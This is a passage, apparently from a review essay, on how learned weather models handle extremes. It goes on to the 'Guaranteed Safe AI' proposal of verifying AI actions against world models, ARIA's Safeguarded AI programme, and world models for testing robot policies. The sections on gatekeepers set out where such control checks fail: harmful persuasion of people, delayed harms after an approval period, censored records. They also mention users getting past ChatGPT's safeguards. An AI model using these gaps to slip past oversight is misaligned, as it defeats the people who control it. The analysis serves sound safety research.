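Developers trained the learned models in this comparison on squared error, so each forecasts something close to the average of the possible outcomes. HRES produces one possible course of the weather. Suppose a town's record is 39 degrees, HRES forecasts 40, and on days like this the temperature reaches 40 one time in four and 36 otherwise. A model that forecasts the average would give 37. Over four such days its mean squared error is 3, compared with 12 for a forecast of 40 every time. A test restricted to record days includes only the day when 40 is exactly right and 37 is three degrees too low, so it favours the forecast of 40 and leaves out its three false alarms.

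A test that looks only at extreme events rewards forecasters for predicting them too often, which statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. Wessel and colleagues found the same effect within ECMWF's physical system. In record-breaking heat, HRES, a single run, was warmer than the average of the physical ensemble in more than 80% of cases, with much lower error. Both forecasts come from physics, so a larger error than HRES's on record days does not show that a model lacks physics.

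Zhang and colleagues knew of the dilemma and ran further checks. In one, they selected cases in which both HRES and GraphCast had forecast a record, regardless of what happened, and HRES still did better. Zhang then joined a second team, which scored the same kinds of record in several ways. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, used forecasts for 2022 at lead times from one to ten days. Their rates for heat work out as follows for every 100 records that occurred:

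| Model | Records forecast | Correct | False alarms | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physical) | 152 | 53 | 99 | 47 |
| GraphCast | 60 | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| Aurora | 38 | 27 | 11 | 73 |
| Pangu-Weather | 37 | 18 | 18 | 82 |

Which model is best depends on the user's costs. Suppose someone takes a precaution whenever the model forecasts a record, and suffers a loss whenever a record comes without a forecast. On these counts, following HRES is cheapest when the cost of the precaution divided by the loss (C/L) is below about 0.23. Following Aurora is cheapest from there up to about 0.7, and above that it is cheapest to take no precautions. A hospital that can open a cooling room for very little should follow HRES, but a factory that would have to stop production might do better with Aurora.

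The study's scores rank the models differently for the same reason. HRES generally came first when Biegert and colleagues counted only record events. It fell behind every learned model at the longer lead times on another score, which penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss when the forecast and the outcome are equally far from the record.

Biegert and colleagues also separated the information in a forecast from its calibration. Forecasts from all four models contained roughly the same information about coming records, with Pangu-Weather somewhat behind, and most of the difference in scores came from calibration. A user could correct part of the calibration error by treating a GraphCast forecast just below the record as a warning. When Zhang and colleagues tried similar adjustments on the 2020 data, HRES still performed better. The two studies used different years and partly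 different versions of the models, and neither establishes how much correction can improve the scores.

### Ensembles in the heat of 2022

Comparing one ensemble with another avoids the problem. Wessel and colleagues compared the physical ensemble with two learned ones, Google DeepMind's WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, an operational version of its GenCast model. They used forecasts of temperature over land in 2022, up to five days ahead.

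The learned ensembles handled heat records better than the physical one, the reverse of the earlier result. Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of heat records lay above every member of the physical ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for WeatherGen. The learned ensembles also gave more accurate probabilities of a record, which Wessel and colleagues measured with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's score for records was 24% better than the physical ensemble's. Records occurred about 1.5 times as often as the physical ensemble's probabilities implied, while WeatherNext 2 was close to calibrated.

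Four and a half days ahead, all the ensembles gave similar forecasts for London on 19 July 2022. As the day approached, the physical ensemble narrowed around values that were too low, and 12 hours ahead every member still forecast a temperature below the one that occurred. The learned ensembles, especially WeatherGen, kept giving substantial probability to temperatures near the correct one. For Brussels, they at first forecast too much heat and later corrected it.

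The physical ensemble missed records despite its physics, largely because its members were too close together, mostly on the warm side. This is a common fault in physical forecasts near the ground and has little to do with extremes as such. Wessel and colleagues also tested a version with a simple statistical correction, fitted to forecasts from 2018 and 2019. The correction removed most of the misses, leaving only 9–16% of records above every member, about as few as for WeatherNext 2. The number of members cannot explain the improvement, since the corrected ensemble had 51 and the uncorrected one 50. But the corrected ensemble forecast records too often, and the learned ensembles still had better Brier scores.

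The learned models' lead also depends on the data used to check the forecasts. Wessel and colleagues used ECMWF's operational analysis for their main results, and developers had fine-tuned both learned models on that type of data. When they switched to ERA5, the lead became inconsistent, and three days ahead the physical ensemble had the better Brier score for records. Against readings from 5,778 weather stations, the learned models led again, but by a smaller margin. At the stations, 50–52% of records were above every member of the learned ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physical one. Some of these misses come from comparing a thermometer at one point with a forecast for a grid square.

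Wessel and colleagues tested one year and one variable, and they used the physical ensemble as it was in 2022, before ECMWF increased its resolution. Temperature near the ground varies smoothly and provides large samples, unlike cyclones and extreme rain. They say their results do not rule out limits on what learned models can do beyond their training data. They did not test cold or wind, the other two hazards on which HRES had done better. Physics World reported that the team behind the first study was now testing learned ensembles too.

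*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) scored archived forecasts of the 2025 tropical cyclones from WeatherNext 2 (called FGN in the paper). For about 90% of the 41 storms with enough data, the model gave a higher probability to the storm's actual positions than the physical ensemble did. But it tended to underestimate the strongest winds in the first part of the forecast, when the physical ensemble was closer to the analysis, so the success with heat does not carry over to every extreme.

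### Storms missing from the training data

A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but absent from the historical record. Waiting for enough of them to evaluate a model is impractical, so Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) created artificial ones in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They removed strong storms from the training data of a learned model, FourCastNet, and then tested it on even stronger storms.

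They prepared five versions of the ERA5 record for 1979–2015:

- the full record;
- a record without any moment at which air pressure somewhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which roughly removes every cyclone of Categories 3 to 5, the major storms on the five-step hurricane scale;
- a record of the same reduced size, with all the major cyclones kept and ordinary moments removed at random;
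- two records without major cyclones in just one ocean basin, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific.

They trained five models on each record, 25 in all, and tested them on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023. They ran each forecast from 51 slightly different states to allow for uncertainty about the starting conditions.

The models trained on the full record forecast the storms' growth fairly well, though somewhat too weakly. Those trained with a random quarter of the data removed did about as well, so the smaller amount of data does not explain why the models trained without major cyclones failed. In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds rose by 85 miles per hour in a day. Almost all the forecasts from models trained with major storms reached Category 5 pressure. Every forecast from the models trained without them had Lee weakening at first and then recovering slowly, to about Category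 3. When the researchers started these models from a storm already stronger than any tropical storm in their training, the models forecast that it would weaken towards the strengths in their training data.

Routine scores would not have revealed the fault. The models trained without major cyclones forecast global weather, weaker cyclones and the tracks of the strongest storms about as well as the other models did. Nothing in the output showed that the forecasts were unreliable, which makes the failure especially dangerous for anyone deciding whether to evacuate a coast.

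Some knowledge did transfer between oceans. Models trained without major storms from just one basin still forecast intensification there, and for 3 of 13 western Pacific storms they matched the models trained on all the data. Storms outside the tropics did not help, although many have equally low pressure. They draw their energy from temperature contrasts between air masses, whereas tropical cyclones draw theirs from heat released as moist air rises and condenses, so similarly low pressure comes with different wind patterns.

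The experiment covers one type of event and one fairly old model, which Sun and colleagues chose because training a newer one 25 times would take too much computing power. They expect the result to hold for other learned models because these learn in much the same way, but no one has repeated the experiment on an ensemble like WeatherNext 2.

### Rare here, or rare everywhere

In April 2024 a storm brought Dubai about 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, averaged over a square 100 km wide. The highest such total for that area in the training data was 33 mm, yet GraphCast and AIFS predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead. In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) explain this by distinguishing regional gray swans from global ones. A regional gray swan is stronger than anything in the local record, but the training data contain similar events elsewhere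 that are at least as strong, whereas a global one is stronger than every similar event in the training data. The Dubai storm was regional, since storms of the same type had brought as much rain or more to other parts of the Northern Hemisphere.

To test the explanation, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned GraphCast on altered data. They capped the rain in similar storms outside Dubai at 30 mm per 12 hours and left Dubai's own data unchanged. The forecast for Dubai then fell to just over 30 mm, although the model still predicted the circulation correctly and its global scores barely changed. So the original forecast depended on distant storms. This test is harder to interpret than removing the cyclones, because the capped totals are false and training on them might remove an ability to go beyond the record that the model previously had.

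Learned weather models can forecast rare events poorly even when their training data includes similar ones. In five other storms with 90 to 100 mm of rain in 12 hours, GraphCast's five-day forecasts peaked at 30 to 60 mm, although its training data included a similar storm with 126 mm. Sun and colleagues attribute part of this error to the blurring caused by training on squared error.

This distinction also affects the dispute over record heat. Zhang and colleagues and Wessel and colleagues both defined a record by place and month, so a day that breaks the record in London could be an ordinary summer day in Seville. Neither study separated such records from heat with no counterpart anywhere. The learned ensembles may therefore have done well largely because their training data included similar heat from other places. That would be consistent with FourCastNet's failure on cyclones for which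 it had no such examples.

### Supplying the missing events

Better data can help when events have occurred but a reanalysis represents them badly. The ERA5 reanalysis, for example, underestimates the strongest winds in cyclones. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a learned model trained on both global analyses and a database of cyclones. Its intensity forecasts were better than those of specialised regional models, and its developers have run it live since June 2025.

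Storms with no observed counterpart have to be simulated. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) slightly changed the starting conditions in a forecast of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. The altered Fiona followed a track like that of Hurricane Sandy, which turned west into the US East Coast in 2012, and its central pressure fell more than 20 hectopascals below Sandy's. They suggest using such storms as training data, among other things. Nobody can check an invented storm against observations, so it can be no more reliable than the weather model that produced it. For this reason Sun and colleagues favour physics-based simulations over generative models, which have not yet been shown to produce realistic extremes beyond their own training data.

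Until such methods are shown to work, Zhang and colleagues recommend running physical and learned models side by side. They found that the learned models tended to go wrong on the same events, perhaps because they share training data. A second learned model is therefore a weak check on the first, and a physical model is a better check because its errors have different causes. Open environments have no physical model to run alongside a learned one, and a second world model trained on the same logs would probably miss the same events as the first.

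## The proposal to check AI actions against a world model

Weather services use learned models to inform people, who then decide what to do. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes using a world model to help decide whether an AI system may act. In the designs it describes, a program checks the predicted effects of each of the AI's outputs before that output can reach the outside world.

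Dalrymple and colleagues begin with the limits of testing. Testers can find examples of unsafe behaviour, but finding none does not show that none exist. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Testers also assume that the AI will be used in conditions like those of the test, which is doubtful for an AI that changes its own surroundings. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want developers of dangerous systems to meet a standard like the one for aircraft and nuclear plants, with a stated limit on the probability of harm.

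### The path of one proposed action

The gatekeeper consists of a world model, a safety specification written in mathematical form, and a verifier. The verifier is a program that tries to prove that an AI's output will meet the specification if the world behaves as the model describes. If it succeeds, it issues a certificate that others can check, which may be a proof that no violation can happen or a proven upper limit on the probability of one. The AI can remain a black box because the proof concerns what its output would do, not how the AI produced it.

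Suppose an AI controls a city's electricity supply. The city uses 550 megawatts (MW). A local gas plant generates 200 MW, and a transmission line brings in the other 350 MW. The line overheats above 500 MW. Imported power is currently cheaper, so the AI proposes cutting the gas plant to 100 MW for the next half hour.

The proposal goes to the gatekeeper before it reaches the plant. The specification here is that the line must never carry more than 500 MW during that half hour. If nothing else changes, the line will carry 450 MW, which is within the limit. But the world model must also cover other possible changes. Suppose it allows demand to fall anywhere between 520 and 590 MW, and clouds to cut rooftop solar power by up to 30 MW. In the worst case the line would carry 590 + 30 − 100 = 520 MW. The verifier can't prove that the specification holds, so the gatekeeper blocks the proposal and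 the plant stays at 200 MW. If the AI then proposes a cut to 130 MW, the worst case is 490 MW, and the gatekeeper lets the instruction reach the plant.

Blocking an action can also be unsafe. If a storm had just reduced the line's capacity to 400 MW, leaving the plant at 200 MW would risk an overload, since the worst case is 420 MW. The model must therefore also predict the result of doing nothing. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan of a British research programme, Ammann suggests specifications that limit the probability of harm relative to doing nothing.

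The grid model combines two kinds of knowledge. The flow along the line follows from the laws of electric circuits, but demand depends on what hundreds of thousands of people do with their heaters and ovens. Dalrymple and colleagues expect such mixtures, with strong models of the engineering and weaker ones of the people. They rank world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked:

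- Level 0 has no explicit model.
- Level 1 is a trained black-box simulator.
- Level 2 is a learned system that generates causal models, which people can test against models from the scientific literature.
- Level 3 consists of causal models that human experts have fully audited.
- Level 4 consists of models with a formal proof that they agree with the laws of physics.
- Level 5 again has no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world.

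ECMWF's learned model would be at level 1 of the scale, which mostly ranks models by how far people can inspect them or prove things about them. No level requires a record of successful forecasts, although that record is why forecasters accepted learned weather models.

### Soundness before exactness

The model in the grid example gave a range that demand would stay within, not an exact prediction. Such a model is a sound overapproximation, meaning that it includes every outcome that can happen and may include some that can't.

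Soundness is enough for the following reason. Let R be the set of outcomes that could really follow an action, M the set the model allows, and S the set the specification accepts.

- Soundness means that R lies within M.
- The verifier proves that M lies within S.
- It follows that R lies within S, so every outcome that could really happen is acceptable.

M must be sound to keep accidents from getting through, but this argument does not require it to be close to R. Precision matters because an imprecise model makes the gatekeeper block useful actions. If the model's range for demand were 480 to 650 MW, the plant could not go below 180 MW, 60 MW more than with the narrower range, and the city would burn more gas than it needed to. If the model allowed for any demand at all, it would certainly be sound, but the gatekeeper would block everything.

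Soundness is a stricter requirement than any that weather models meet. Even with a perfectly calibrated ensemble of 51 forecasts, the outcome should exceed the highest forecast about once in 52 times. Some of the heat records of 2022 were above every member of the WeatherNext 2 ensemble, although its probabilities were close to calibrated. A gatekeeper that treated the ensemble's range as the full set of possible temperatures would have been wrong each time. Daily scoring can show that events forecast at 1% happen about 1% of the time, but it can't show that an outcome is impossible.

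### Estimating the error from data

When no known law sets the width of the range, it has to come from data. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) show how this can work for a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. They use two models of the robot. One is a short set of equations that gives its next position and heading from its current ones and a command for speed and turning. The other is a detailed simulator with random variation, which stands in for the real robot.

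The simulation gap is a limit on how far apart the two models are on average:

|E f̂(x, u, w) − f(x, u)| ≤ γ(x, u)

Here x is the robot's state, u is the command, f is the next state according to the equations, and f̂ is the next state in the simulator. w is the simulator's random variation, and E is the average over w. The limit γ can vary with the state and command.

To estimate γ, the researchers choose test states so that every possible state is within a small distance ε of one of them. From each test state they try every command, run the simulator 1,000 times and average the results. A computer then fits the lowest curve that is at or above the difference between the two models at every tested point. The researchers add one margin for the states between the test points and another because an average of 1,000 runs only approximates the true average. Collecting the data took about 8.7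 hours, and the fitting took five seconds.

A controller can then plan with the simple equations, plus or minus γ, and stay that much further from obstacles. An earlier controller, whose gap ignored the simulator's randomness, hit an obstacle in 44 of 1,000 simulated runs. The new one hit none in 1,000, which is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 0.3%. All the runs started from the same position.

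Sangeerth and colleagues state a guarantee of 95.95%, but it covers only the robot's average path. If a robot has to go through a doorway, and half its runs hit the left post and half the right, its average path still goes through the middle. The researchers acknowledge this limit and plan to work on guarantees for individual paths.

The 95.95% figure is also doubtful. The guarantee has to allow for the chance that the estimate is wrong, and by the paper's formula this allowance must be at least M/(δ²N), where M is a limit on the variance, δ is the margin and N is the number of runs. For the robot's position, the paper lists M = 0.007, δ = 0.01 and N = 1,000, which gives at least 7%, but it reports 0.28%. With all the listed settings, the overall guarantee would be about 57%. Either some of the settings are misprinted or the guarantee is much weaker than stated.

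The method assumes that the robot stays within a bounded area and chooses from a finite list of commands, 441 in this case, and that the random variation has limited variance. It also assumes Lipschitz continuity, meaning that a small change in the starting state leads to only a small change in what follows. Without this property, the results at the test points would provide no information about the states between them.

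These are reasonable assumptions for a wheeled robot on a flat floor. But in a computer network, one wrong character in a command can erase a disk, so nearby states can have very different futures. The method also requires trying every command from states all over the area, which is safe in a simulator but not on a live power grid. The bound applies to the distance between two models. Sangeerth and colleagues assume that the detailed simulator is close to reality, and list measuring the gap with real-world data as future work.

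### Objections and replies

In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) argued that the three-part design only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world closely enough. He maintains a widely used software-testing tool and likes formal verification, the mathematical proof that a system meets a requirement within a stated model. But he would rather researchers spent the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking directly why it would or wouldn't.

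His example is a proposal that machines for making DNA should first prove each sequence safe for humans. He estimates that this would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since biologists do not yet know what much of the RNA in the human body does. Dalrymple and colleagues list a similar application.

The proposal can be partly defended because a check can be sound without being exact. A model could reject every sequence that might code for a protein able to carry a virus into human cells, without predicting how ill the virus would make someone. This would also reject some useful gene therapies, but it is a much smaller task than simulating a human body. It still requires a sound way to predict which proteins have this ability, and it would not cover toxins, which harm people without infecting them.

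A person's possible behaviours are harder to bound than a protein's. Dalrymple and colleagues propose to represent each person by a set of possible behaviours and to have the verifier check the specification against every behaviour in the set. This works where something outside the mind limits the set. For example, a driver can't brake harder than the tyres allow, and a city can't draw more power than its wiring carries.

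Suppose the AI that runs the grid wants to send a message to an engineer at the power company. The engineer might respond in almost any way, including by opening the wrong breaker. If the world model allows for every possible response, the gatekeeper must block every message. If the model leaves some responses out, someone has to justify leaving them out, and no law of psychology does. This is the most serious objection to the proposal, because many of the harms people fear from advanced AI involve persuading or deceiving someone. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a rule against harmful advice from a chatbot would need a very detailed world model.

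One of their replies to doubts about world models in general is that every method of making AI safe rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so that regulators and the public can dispute them. This is an advantage for a model that consists of equations or a readable program. It is a much smaller one for a learned black box, whose assumptions are hidden in millions of fitted numbers, and the comparison with weather models is attractive because of the success of learned black boxes in forecasting.

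Another reply is that an AI can threaten humanity only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and if such an AI is possible, an accurate enough world model must be possible too. But an AI with a harmful plan only has to be right about that plan, while a gatekeeper has to be right about every plan it allows. An AI's ability to act well also doesn't mean that anyone can turn its knowledge into a model people can check. An AI can also do harm by accident without understanding the world.

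The guarantee weakens over longer time horizons. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps will meet its specification in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in ten thousand for each half-hour step on the grid, the guaranteed minimum is 99.5% over a day (48 steps) but only about 17% over a year (17,520 steps). These figures are pessimistic because a wrong prediction does not always lead to harm.

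Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest approving an AI only for a limited period, after which it shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless it has passed a new check. Each new check starts from fresh measurements, as each weather forecast does, which should reduce the model's errors. But a year still has 17,520 half-hours, so checking more often does not raise the 17% unless ε itself falls. Some harms also appear only after the period ends. A change to the grid's control software could pass the check for the next half hour and cause a blackout a month later.

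They also expect AI to help. Language models could write world models as readable programs, and AI systems could find proofs that would take human specialists too long. The hope for proofs is stronger, because a few hundred lines of code can check a proof, however hard it was to find. A world model can be checked only by comparing it with the world. AI can produce more candidate models, but not observations of events that have not happened. As AI takes over the proofs, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to examine.

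A working demonstration would settle more than these arguments can. The 2024 paper sketches eight applications in a few lines each, ranging from translating computer code to stabilising the climate. For code translation, the world model consists of limits on the program's inputs and on what an attacker can do. For medical diagnosis, it covers the human body and the environmental causes of disease, with no indication of where such a model would come from.

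### Predicting the effect of an action nobody has taken

A gatekeeper has to predict the effects of an AI's actions, and a world model that has accurately predicted what happens without the AI can still be badly wrong about what happens when the AI acts.

Suppose the grid's human operators ran the gas plant at 100 MW for 1,000 half-hours last year, all but ten of them on mild nights, when demand was low. The line never overloaded on those nights, but it overloaded in four of the ten half-hours on cold evenings. A model that learned only the link between the plant's output and overloads would estimate the risk at 4 in 1,000, or 0.4%. This figure would stay correct as long as the operators kept to their habits, and a year of scoring would confirm it.

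Unlike the operators, the AI cuts the plant's output whenever imports are cheap. If one in five of those half-hours falls on a cold evening, the line would overload in 0.2 × 40% = 8% of them, 20 times as often as the model predicts. The model's prediction is too low because the operators' good judgement had made low output look safe.

In causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect, this is the difference between seeing and doing:

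P(overload | plant is low) = 0.4%, but P(overload | AI sets the plant low) = 8%

The developers could correct the model by adding temperature and time of day to its inputs. It would then estimate the risk on cold evenings at about 40%, although ten cases are too few to distinguish a risk of 15% from one of 70%. But if the operators had also been acting on something nobody recorded, such as a phone call saying that the steelworks would be closed that evening, the record would make the cut look safer than it is even on cold evenings, and more data of the same kind would not help.

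Zou, a safety researcher at the University of York, gives a similar example from driving in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (2026). A model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but the people responsible for a driverless car's safety need to know how its safety changes when visibility gets worse or its sensors become less reliable. Zou argues that this takes causal knowledge, which most current world models are not designed to represent explicitly.

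Missing data causes a related failure, even when the record contains no misleading habits. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse delivery robot that trains mostly in the main corridor and then finds a shortcut it has rarely used. Its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe because its data includes none of the forklifts that drive there. Delgrange proposes that the verifier mark such a route as uncertified until there is enough data on it.

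Delgrange recommends building on a method that keeps every model that fits the data so far and accepts a change in behaviour only if it is an improvement under all of them. In the shortcut example, some of those models would include forklifts and some would not, so the robot would stay in the corridor. The method works for small problems with a lot of data, but Delgrange acknowledges that it does not scale to general environments. He also warns that many existing ways of guaranteeing safety during learning assume an accurate model of the dangers or complete knowledge of the environment, and that these assumptions fail in open settings. His paper sets out a research agenda and reports no experiments.

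The direct way to learn what an action does is to try it, preferably at random, so that nobody's judgement affects which cases are recorded. Grid operators could vary the plant's output by a few megawatts on quiet nights, but they could not responsibly cut it by half on the coldest evening of the year, even though the effect of that cut is what a gatekeeper would most need to predict correctly.

### Blocked actions leave no record

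Once a gatekeeper is running, its operator can observe the outcomes of only the actions it allows. Suppose the AI proposes 10,000 actions in a year. The gatekeeper allows 9,000, and three of them cause harm. The operator can calculate that one in 3,000 allowed actions caused harm, but can't tell how many of the 1,000 blocked actions would have done so. It might be 900 or none. Statisticians call such a record censored, because the method of collecting it hides some of the outcomes.

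A gatekeeper's warning always prevents the event it warns of, so its false alarms can't be told apart from its correct warnings. False alarms in weather forecasting can be counted, because a forecast of record heat does not stop the heat. In a comparison of forecasts for 2022, Biegert and colleagues found that HRES had forecast many heat records that never occurred.

Even a year without harm would not show that the gatekeeper worked, because the AI might not have proposed anything harmful. It would also be little help in predicting what would happen if the operator relaxed the rules, because nobody would have seen the results of the newly allowed actions.

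Censoring also affects how the model learns. If developers retrain it on the record, the new data contain only allowed actions. Accidents will eventually expose the risks the model underestimates, but the gatekeeper will keep blocking the actions that would correct its overestimates. The model may stay too cautious indefinitely. The people who depend on the system will notice only the delays and costs, and they will want to loosen the rules without any evidence about which ones are too strict.

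A trial period would remove some of the censoring. The gatekeeper could make predictions while human operators stayed in control and ignored them, much as ECMWF ran its learned model for sixteen months before putting it into service. If the operators did something the gatekeeper would have blocked, the result would be recorded. But experienced operators rarely do anything very dangerous, so the trial would mainly test the gatekeeper on easy cases. The operator could also let through a small random share of blocked actions, which makes sense when mistakes are easy to undo. For actions that might cause a disaster, the record has to stay censored, and the evidence must come from the indirect tests that Parker recommends when direct ones are too dangerous.

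### What became of the plan at ARIA

The largest attempt to build such a system is *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious research. David Dalrymple, the lead author of the 2024 paper, originally directed it. The programme began in mid-2024 and runs until the end of 2027.

The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. Its backers hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers. The first of three strands would develop the languages and software for writing world models and checking proofs. The second, on machine learning, would produce AI systems that could use these tools, and the third would apply the results to real problems.

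In November 2025 the agency announced that it had stopped the machine-learning strand shortly before the deadline for applications to its second phase. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025), Dalrymple said that AI companies' models had improved faster than he expected and that many of the abilities the strand was meant to develop would probably arrive soon without it. He also thought it more likely than not that no applicant would win funding. According to Ammann, who now directs the programme, the £18 million set aside for the strand, nearly a third of the total budget, went to the software tools.

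Ammann's second reason for the change of direction is that international agreement on gatekeepers in time to matter has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient instead. The first reason concerns the speed of AI progress and the second concerns international politics, so neither is a concession to the critics of world models.

The new priorities nevertheless move away from open environments. Work on applications now starts with cybersecurity, which Ammann considers urgent because AI is getting better at attacking computer systems. She also sees an unusual opportunity there, since an American military research programme has already shown that formally verified software can withstand sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a crewed helicopter. AI could speed up writing the proofs for large systems, which has always been slow.

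Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections that now link parts of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. He also valued the faster feedback in information technology, an advantage that forecasters get from daily weather.

A world model can come closest to being complete when its environment is software, because people wrote the rules by which software runs. Even there, the model can be incomplete. The 2024 paper mentions that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical behaviour of the underlying hardware, which the proofs did not cover. A firewall also does not judge an AI's proposals, so a successful one would be little evidence that a gatekeeper could judge them. Hatfield-Dodds favours using AI to write formally verified software, but argued in his talk that this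 is no substitute for work on the safety of AI itself.

Ammann still lists the power grid among later applications. For systems like it, she describes a main controller, a backup controller and a runtime monitor that compares incoming observations with the model's predictions. By May 2026 the programme had committed all its money for tools but still had some left for applications. She considers it an open question how fast the methods can move beyond cybersecurity, and whether that will justify another call for applications in 2027.

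## Game and robot policies tested inside learned world models

A gatekeeper needs a model that predicts what an action will do. Robotics researchers already build such models for a small part of the world, typically a table with a few objects and a robot arm. Because a dropped cup does little harm, they can let the real arm fail, count the failures and compare them with the model's predictions. A gatekeeper's record would be less complete, because it would lack the outcomes of the actions it blocked.

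Many of these researchers use the model only to test a policy, the program that chooses a robot's next movement from what its cameras show. Others train the policy inside the model, adjusting it repeatedly to improve its performance there. A model that works well for testing can still be badly misleading when used for training, and a gatekeeper's situation may resemble either use.

### Running a robot inside a generated video

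Testing a policy on a real robot is slow. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites one project in which 2,500 test runs took 100 hours of human work. Someone has to watch the arm and put the objects back after each run, and their positions always vary slightly. Conventional simulators avoid this work, but they require someone to build a digital copy of every scene, and they handle cloth and complicated contact poorly.

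A video world model replaces the scene with generated video. At the start of the test, the policy receives a real camera image of the table and outputs a short series of arm movements. The model uses the image and movements to generate the next stretch of video, as the robot's cameras would have recorded it. The policy then responds to the generated video with more movements, and the loop continues until the task ends. In Ma and colleagues' benchmark, a complete test chains together 20 to 30 of these stretches.

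The result is a video, so a person or a vision-language model (an AI system that answers questions about images) has to judge whether the robot succeeded. Ma and colleagues had people compare each generated run with the real one. A run scored three points for the right outcome in a realistic video, two for the right outcome in a flawed video, one for a wrong outcome in a stable video, and zero otherwise. They collected 324,000 stretches of video, enough for roughly 11,000 to 16,000 complete tests.

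They concluded that the best models for testing policies were the ones that kept the robot following its commands over long runs, not the ones with the most photorealistic frames. A blurred video that shows the block on the floor is more useful than a sharp one that wrongly shows it in the gripper.

### How closely the predictions matched

The highest agreement with real robots comes from Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*. They tested their model, HF-WM, on six policies from a public leaderboard. Each policy had attempted the same 90 sessions on real robots, 540 in all. For each session, HF-WM received the first camera image and the policy's sequence of actions, and generated the rest of the video. GPT-5 then judged from the video whether the robot had succeeded.

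The predicted success rates differed from the real ones by 2.4 percentage points on average. The correlation between them was 0.983, where 1 would put all six points on a rising straight line. The predicted ranking matched the real one except for a tie between two policies whose real results differed by one success.

In *DreamTrue*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) compared their model with a conventional physics simulator instead of real robots. Four policies attempted three two-armed tasks, such as hitting a block with a hammer, in 60 fixed scenes. People judged the generated videos without knowing which model had made them. Across 24 combinations of policy, task and visual setting, the predicted success rates differed from the simulator's by 7.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12.9 for an earlier model, Ctrl-World. Each combination had only ten runs, so one run changes the success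 rate by 10 points, more than the average error. Simulators also have errors of their own, so agreement with one doesn't establish that the model predicts how policies perform on real robots.

In both studies, the model replayed actions that the policy had already taken elsewhere. In *PlayWorld*, Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) instead let the policies act inside the model, responding to its generated images. They made 18 policies of widely varying skill and gave each one 20 trials on a real robot and 50 in the model, on tasks such as putting a carrot in a bowl and folding a towel. The correlation between results in the model and on the robot was 0.877.

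Scardecchia and Yang (2026), in *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, also let policies act inside the model, using three policies on 17 tasks. Across five versions of the model, the correlations with real success ranged from 0.49 to 0.62. Such models turn random noise into video in a series of steps, and when the researchers cut these from ten to two to save computing, the correlations ranged from 0.15 to 0.67.

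| Study | Policies | Source of the actions | Compared with | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tu and colleagues | 6 | Earlier runs | Real robots | 0.983 |
| Li and colleagues | 4 | Earlier runs | Simulator | 0.964 |
| Yin and colleagues | 18 | Policy acting in the model | Real robots | 0.877 |
| Scardecchia and Yang | 3 | Policy acting in the model | Real robots | 0.49–0.62 |

The replayed actions probably explain part of this pattern. If a policy reaches for a cup and misses, its camera shows an empty gripper, so it reaches again. The recorded actions then include a second reach, which reveals that the first one failed. A gatekeeper would have no such hint, because it has to judge a plan before anyone carries it out. The studies also differ in their tasks, policies and judges, so nobody can say how much the replay contributes.

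The correlation is also uncertain when few policies are tested. With six policies, a measured correlation of 0.983 is compatible with a true value as low as about 0.84. With 18 policies and a measured correlation of 0.877, the plausible range for the true value is about 0.69 to 0.95. Running more sessions would make the six policies' success rates more precise, but would reveal little about a seventh policy that fails in a new way.

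Random variation in the trials also lowers the measured correlations. Twenty trials leave a standard error of 11 points on the success rate of a policy that succeeds half the time. If the true success rates of the 18 policies had a standard deviation of 25 points, even a perfect model's predictions would correlate with the measured rates at only about 0.91. The result Yin and colleagues obtained may therefore be close to the best they could have measured.

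### Ranking policies and predicting failures

A developer choosing between two versions of a policy only needs the world model to rank them correctly, so many errors do no harm. If the model makes every grasp a little too easy, all the policies look better than they are, but their order stays the same.

A gatekeeper needs the probability that an action will fail, and a high correlation between predicted and real success rates doesn't guarantee that a model gets this probability right. Suppose five policies succeed 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90% of the time, and a model predicts 55, 65, 75, 85 and 95%. The ranking is perfect and the correlation is exactly 1, but each predicted failure rate is half the true one.

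Ctrl-World made an error of this kind in the comparison by Li and colleagues. The line that best fits its results is

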